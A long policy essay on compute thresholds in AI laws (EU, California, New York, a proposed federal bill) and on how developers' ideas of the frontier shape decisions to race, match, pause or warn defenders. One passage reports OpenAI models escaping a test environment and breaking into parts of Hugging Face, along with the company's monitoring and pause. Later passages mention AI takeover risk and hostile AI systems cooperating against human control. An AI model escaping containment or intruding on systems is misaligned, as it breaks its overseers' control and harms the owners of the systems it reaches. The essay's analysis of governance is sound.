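Legislators can write a threshold into a statute or let an agency set it. A statute is harder to challenge in court but also harder to update. The Institute for Law & AI warns, though, that an American agency usually has to publish a proposal and answer public comments, which can take several months to several years.

Agencies also have less room to interpret old wording than they used to. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and the court accepted the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright*. A court would now choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute, so an agency that stretched "frontier model" to cover a new kind of system could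 easily lose. The Institute for Law & AI therefore advises Congress to say so explicitly if it wants an agency to be able to update the definition.

In California, by contrast, late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to a bill analysis from the state legislature. Instead, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. New York's regulator will also recommend changes, from 2028. It has a general power to make rules, but a rule can't normally override a number in a statute.

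Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would explicitly allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the thresholds, but not to lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the thresholds, since they let developers build capable models with less computation. Yet if the Under Secretary found that dangerous models were being built with less than $10^{26}$, he or she could not lower the threshold to cover them.

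American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

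### The same line two years later

Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2}\approx1.1\times10^{25}$$

in two years. A model trained with just over $10^{26}$ operations will by then be as capable as one that would need $9\times10^{26}$ today. A developer could reproduce the abilities of today's borderline model with a ninth of the computation, and none of the American definitions would cover the result. The European presumption would, but only just.

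The rate may be faster than threefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about sixfold, which would cut the requirement by a factor of 36 after two years, to $2.8\times10^{24}$, well below even the European threshold. That estimate is very uncertain, so nobody can say with confidence how quickly a threshold becomes outdated.

Based on the same researchers' estimate of how much extra computation raises capability, a ninefold gain in efficiency adds about 9 points on the ECI. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 28 points in two years. A model exactly at the threshold would then be about 9 points more capable than its counterpart two years earlier, but about 19 points further behind the best model.

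Whether the threshold is now too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch dangerous abilities, it should be lowered, because models with the abilities it used to catch now fall below it. It should be raised if the aim is to single out the leading developers, since a growing number of models far from the frontier exceed it. SB 53 reflects both purposes. The Department of Technology's recommendations should keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, but the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law.

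### Ability that the total misses

Even if officials updated the threshold every month, it would miss some sources of ability. Caputo's main concern is reasoning at the time of use. More computing at that stage can raise a model's score substantially, as the tests with different budgets showed, but it isn't training. Counting it under the EU Act would require a very broad reading of the phrase about cumulative training computation. The amounts are also tiny compared with those used in training. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model needs about $8\times10^{11}$ operations to produce a token, so 100 million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem would take about two millionths as much computation as training the model.

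The American definitions do count reinforcement learning, but an operation used for it may not add the same ability as an operation used in the original training run. The ECI record began rising nearly twice as fast around the time reasoning models arrived. Caputo notes that regulators could once roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs, which made computation a useful trigger. Two models trained with the same total computation may now differ considerably if they divide it differently between the original training run and reinforcement learning.

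In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and the smaller model gains abilities produced by the larger one's training. New York's legislature anticipated this, and the version of the Act it passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). The amended Act has no such clause, and neither does California's. A company that distils its own frontier model keeps its duties as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the smaller model. A second company that trains on the first one's outputs may have no duties. The old clause would have been hard to enforce, though, because it required proving whose outputs were in the training data.

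### Other places to draw the line

The Institute for Law & AI calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A law could instead measure capability directly with tests, which don't become outdated as training becomes more efficient. But the results arrive only after training, too late to govern development, and a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to put little effort into testing its own model.

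California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, was a compromise. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much *in 2024*. If training efficiency tripled each year, the second clause would by 2026 have covered models trained with as few as about $1.1\times10^{25}$ operations, without an amendment. However, the most capable models at the time had used $5\times10^{25}$ operations or fewer, so developers might have had no model trained with $10^{26}$ operations to compare theirs with.

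A threshold set relative to the best model also rises automatically as models improve, and keeps the category small. But a developer can't know before training how good its competitors' models will be when it finishes, and the best model may be secret. As with any relative definition, a model such as GLM-5.3, which could attack browsers while months behind the frontier, might drop out of the category while still being dangerous.

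A related idea is to cover models that regulators don't yet understand. American law takes this approach to chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs a licence. For AI, someone would still have to decide when a model was understood well enough to no longer count as new.

Spending is easier to audit than capability, but a given sum buys more computation as chips get cheaper. The effect of a spending test also depends on how a law combines it with other tests. The final version of SB 1047 dropped the capability clause and required both $10^{26}$ operations and a training cost above $100 million. In 2024 the cost condition excluded no model that met the compute condition, because that much computation already cost more than $100 million. It would have excluded more models as prices fell. Requiring both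 tests helps avoid burdening small developers, but it can miss capable models that would be covered if meeting either test were enough.

### Computation as a first filter

Computation can be a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, even though most of these objections show that it is a poor measure of danger. In California, a large developer whose model crosses the line has to set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assess its models against them, but crossing the line doesn't block a release. A harmless model above the line therefore requires some testing and paperwork. Similarly, the federal bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, however much computation went into it, only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

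The filter's more serious errors are the dangerous models it misses, since they may never reach the second stage. The American definitions provide no other way for a model to be covered. Even the bill's emergency power applies only to frontier models, so it couldn't be used on a dangerous model trained with $9\times10^{25}$ operations. A lower threshold for particular fields would help. The revoked executive order set one at $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but neither the state laws nor the federal bill kept it.

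The European arrangement handles such cases better, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the $10^{25}$ threshold. This leaves developers with some uncertainty, since staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will stay out of the category.

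## What strategies follow from different ideas of the frontier

Developers and governments have to decide whether the most advanced AI work should speed up, slow down or stop, and their answers depend partly on what they take the frontier to be. The same index score can support opposite advice, depending on whether they use it to judge who is ahead in a race or how close any model is to a danger point.

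### A race with a leader

People who see a race believe that the leader gains something lasting, such as customers, military power or the chance to set safety standards. Anthropic made the commercial case in a pitch to investors that later leaked, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Public models don't support this prediction so far. Claude Fable 5.2 soon shared first place on the ECI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind.

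Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a different argument, based on safety. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. On this view, a careful company should stay at or near the front.

However, every company can consider itself the careful one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

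One reply is that the leaders should slow down together. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. The leading companies had already signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this is a collective action problem, but think that in that case Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

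A leading company can lose its lead by slowing down alone, but not if its rivals slow down equally. Suppose a company leads by 3.5 ECI points, which is three months of progress at 14 points a year. If it halves its pace and its rival doesn't, the rival gains 7 points a year and draws level in six months. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 3.5 points but takes six months to cover instead of three, which gives everyone else twice as long to prepare for what the leader's model can do.

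An agreement to slow down works only if it binds every developer close behind the leader, so the case for it depends on whether outsiders can detect a large training run that a company wants to hide. If they can't, each signatory has to worry that the others are cheating. Being able to detect hidden runs would greatly weaken the main argument against slowing down.

### A line to match but not push

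Some people once understood Anthropic to have a more modest policy of building models close to the best available without surpassing them. The reasoning was that safety researchers need realistic models to study, and that a model no better than its rivals adds no new dangerous abilities and gives nobody a reason to hurry.

Amodei's public statements were fairly mild. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and had afterwards done "a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

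The stronger version comes from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Anthropic had a policy against advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a long talk with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones. An Anthropic employee who had looked into the company's strategy before joining remembered something vaguer, that the company would think carefully about when to release models.

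The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic presented Claude 3 as better than its competitors. Critics called this a reversal, but conceded that they knew of no public promise by Anthropic to stay behind its rivals. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, had made the company's growth depend on its safety measures, not on its rivals' models.

A plan to train the best models and sell the second-best would fit both the investor pitch and what Branwen remembers, but not Moskovitz's belief, because training a better model moves the frontier even if nobody can buy the model. The published statements show an intention to stay close to the frontier without racing ahead. At least two well-informed people had understood something firmer, and that impression probably helped Anthropic with staff and donors who feared a race, but the statements don't establish that Anthropic broke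 a promise.

Claude 3 Opus barely beat GPT-4 on the ECI, so it was a poor example of pushing the frontier. Fable 5.2 is a much better example because it jumped 5 points, so whatever Anthropic intended in 2022, it does not follow this rule now.

A company also couldn't follow the rule precisely. The top scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is equivalent to two and a half months of progress, so a developer trying to tie the record could overshoot by that much without knowing it.

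A company can also do harm by catching up with the leader, even if it doesn't advance the frontier. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and is willing to use its lead for safety work, but not to fall behind. It can do almost six months of extra testing. If a second company releases a model that is only one month behind, the leader can do less than one month of extra testing.

Under its own policy, Anthropic promises to delay some very capable models only while it has a significant lead. A rival that follows the matching rule would remove that lead and so release Anthropic from the promise, even if the rival meant well.

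A defender of matching could answer that the leader would have hurried anyway. Amodei thought Google's reaction to the events of late 2022 might matter ten times more than anything else. The index can't settle this, because the faster rise that began soon after Claude 3 probably came from reasoning models. The time each company spends testing a finished model before release would be better evidence. If that time shrinks whenever a follower closes the gap, matching isn't harmless. Companies rarely publish the dates needed to check this.

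### A fixed danger point

A third group thinks a model's rank hardly matters, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous whether it is first or fifth. They think its developer should add safeguards or stop, whatever its rivals do. This was the idea behind the first company safety policies, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and that its policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold.

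The capability threshold was only part of the reason. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

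A two-week pause sets a developer back only slightly in a race. At 14 ECI points a year, it amounts to about half a point, too little for the index to detect. Anthropic did not do the same. Axios reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

By then Anthropic had moved away from fixed danger points. The first version of its policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, with an exception for extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund explain that the second version widened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite reversed the starting point. Anthropic now begins with a lower set of safeguards and promises to go further only in certain situations, which the July version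 describes as follows:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
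| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first two rows don't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise to delay applies. Yet this is the situation in which someone who believes in fixed danger points would most want Anthropic to stop. Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

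Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have kept the old promise, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat, though the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

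A harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", because the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control yet races to build it first. They also say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

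It is fair to say that Anthropic "weakened" its policy, since it dropped the pause and turned the strictest security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, though it kept the safeguards already in place. "Quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a list of changes. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives", it replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could be true without answering the accusation, because Anthropic's safeguards could be better than its rivals' and still be inadequate.

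The signatories don't agree on an alternative. They include Nate Soares, who leads an institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI development to go faster.

Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own depends partly on how far behind the nearest careless developer is, which outsiders can estimate. If that developer will have the same dangerous ability in three months, Anthropic's pause would delay the danger by three months at most. If the developer is two years behind, the pause could prevent a great deal of harm, and the argument from competition is much weaker.

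### A warning of what will soon be widespread

The frontier can be seen as a forecast of what many people will be able to do once cheaper and open-weight models catch up. On this view, a delay of three months may still be worth having if somebody uses the time. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed a version of this view when the company announced its pause, speaking of the need to prepare for the same developments "happening outside of OpenAI and in the broader world", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

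The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads an "adaptation buffer". In their work on "societal adaptation", Jamie Bernardi and others divide responses into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it and repairing the damage. For a model that finds software flaws, these might mean limiting who can use it at first, fixing the flaws, and keeping backups in case attackers still get in.

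The length of the buffer strongly affects how many systems are still vulnerable when it ends. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity run from roughly four to seven months. Suppose that a flaw affects a million systems and that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After four months, 62,500 are still open to attack. After seven, about 7,800 are, or one-eighth as many.

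Defenders can also use more of the buffer to prepare if a company discloses a model's possible abilities before release day. OpenAI told Axios about Astra's possible abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) 27 days before it released the model.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading can make society more fragile. If weak models spread first, he says, people build defences against small versions of the problem. But if restrictions hold for years and then fail, the first widespread model may be a very strong one.

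Cotra has two doubts about this. Defence may not win, even with practice. And if AI systems are powerful and hostile to human control, they may cooperate, so people couldn't count on some of them to keep the others in check. Narayanan finds biology a harder case. He agrees that the world is in "a terrible position" on pandemics even without AI, but he would rather control the materials needed to make a pathogen than pause AI. When Cotra asked about a trial showing that AI could already talk high-school students through making smallpox, Narayanan accepted that some form of pause might be justified, provided that open models weren't competitive with the frontier, since attackers would otherwise use those.

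That condition has become harder to meet now that the best open-weight model is so close behind the frontier. A short lag therefore weakens the case for a pause and strengthens the case for building defences, but it also leaves less time to build them.

A good measurement of whether attackers or defenders gain more from better AI would do the most to change this advice. Narayanan wants continual contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. He says that if attackers pulled ahead as models improved, it would suggest there is a capability level at which to consider slowing down.

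### A poor guide to impact

Narayanan argues more broadly that we can tell little from the frontier about when AI will change the world, a position he and Sayash Kapoor set out in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". He compares AI to the internet and the industrial revolution, and expects its effects to be very large but to arrive gradually, over decades.

In the debate he gives two main reasons. The first is that AI systems have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, which takes time, and people are reluctant to let them practise where mistakes have serious consequences. The second is that jobs are bundles of tasks. As AI takes over some tasks, people move to the ones it can't do, so a model that masters one task rarely replaces the whole job at once. On this view, governments should watch what people do with AI, strengthen defences, and be slow to restrict models because of benchmark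 results.

Cotra replies that the first big effects may come before cautious customers adopt AI. AI companies could apply their models almost entirely to AI research, where they have plenty of data and need nobody's permission. The outside world would then see little change until a far more capable system arrived. Criminals would also use AI without waiting for regulators.

The two agreed on several tests that could help settle their debate. Narayanan said he would count it against his view if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell.

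Since then, scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, but the leading models still answer some easy questions inconsistently. Narayanan thought more computing power alone would not fix this kind of unreliability.

Cotra then proposed a stronger test, in which outsiders could see inside AI companies and found AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this finding would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

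METR's November 2026 study of the speed-up at Anthropic comes closer to that test than any earlier work. However, Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the published results don't establish the broad handover of authority that Cotra described. The study supports the premise that research can speed up without outsiders seeing it, but not yet the prediction that the outside world will be caught unprepared.

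### A peak in one field is enough

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, takes Cotra's worry further. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it could be used to build systems that are better at everything else, so an uneven frontier offers little reassurance.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

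These are abrupt changes. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's study was the largest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues turn its estimate, a doubled pace with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. That is what one gets by dividing the acceleration on a multiplicative scale:

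$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.7$$

METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share were still 80%, its contribution would be from 1.2 to 2.4, and the low end would be much less alarming.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
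| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

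Several rows use the same evidence about one company, so the agreement between the rows is less impressive than it looks. The last row is also weak because its February date comes from model runs that were considered very unlikely before METR's study. At that point, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. When the group also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

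The group's record also gives some reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They now put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. Progress could be slower than they predicted on their earlier measures and faster on this one, but forecasters who have to revise in both directions within a year can't yet forecast precisely.

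A common objection is that research has bottlenecks. In an exchange about an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader described the extreme case, in which work other than coding takes half of the time and can't be hurried. If AI makes the coding half eight times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/8}\approx 1.8$$

and even infinitely fast coding couldn't do better than a factor of 2. Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that AI is starting to help with the other half as well. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

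Other close observers disagree about how strongly to respond. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. The article also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they think China could steal the method for training such a system.

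A 2027 date is credible enough to plan for but too uncertain to treat as the expected outcome. Repeating METR's study at Anthropic in six months, and running it at a second company, would do more to change that judgement than another extrapolation from the same data. If these studies found that the pace had fallen back towards normal, that would suggest a one-off gain, while a pace of three or four times normal would make the forecast very hard to dismiss.

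### One model, six kinds of advice

Suppose a company finishes a model that is three months ahead of any rival's and finds that the model has crossed a cyber threshold. Suitable safeguards will take five months to build.

| Idea of the frontier | Advice to the company |
|---|---|
| A race | Build what safeguards it can in three months, then release. Better still, get its rivals to slow down too |
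| A line to match | Don't release until a rival reaches the same level |
| A fixed danger point | Wait five months, even if rivals release first |
| A warning | Tell software makers and governments today, and help them fix the worst flaws within three months |
| A poor guide to impact | Strengthen defences, and find out whether real attackers could use the ability before restricting anything |
| A peak in one field | Check first how much the model speeds up AI research, and limit its use inside the company if the answer is "a lot" |

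The race and the danger point conflict because the safeguards take longer to build than the company's lead will last. If the safeguards took two months, the company could finish them and still release first. An agreement among the leaders to halve their pace would also remove the conflict, because the three-month lead would become six months, long enough to finish the safeguards.

Anthropic's competitor clauses wouldn't help here. They apply to models that cross the company's threshold for AI research, and a rival three months behind would probably count as having such a model "soon".

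The matching rule protects nobody by itself, though it looks cautious in this case. Under it, the company would release in three months, when a rival does, whether or not the safeguards are ready. Adding a fixed danger point makes the rule stricter, because the company would have to wait for both the rival and the safeguards.

A company can warn defenders whether it races, waits or negotiates, and the warning is useful even if the threshold decision later proves mistaken. But it requires the company to reveal that it is ahead, which a company determined to race may not want to do.

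Narayanan and the AI Futures Project can't both be right about how quickly progress inside AI companies will reach everyone else, but both could support making companies reveal how they use AI internally. Narayanan strongly favours this because it restricts freedom much less than limiting open models would, and because it would give the gradual warning that his view depends on. Those who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 need the same information sooner.
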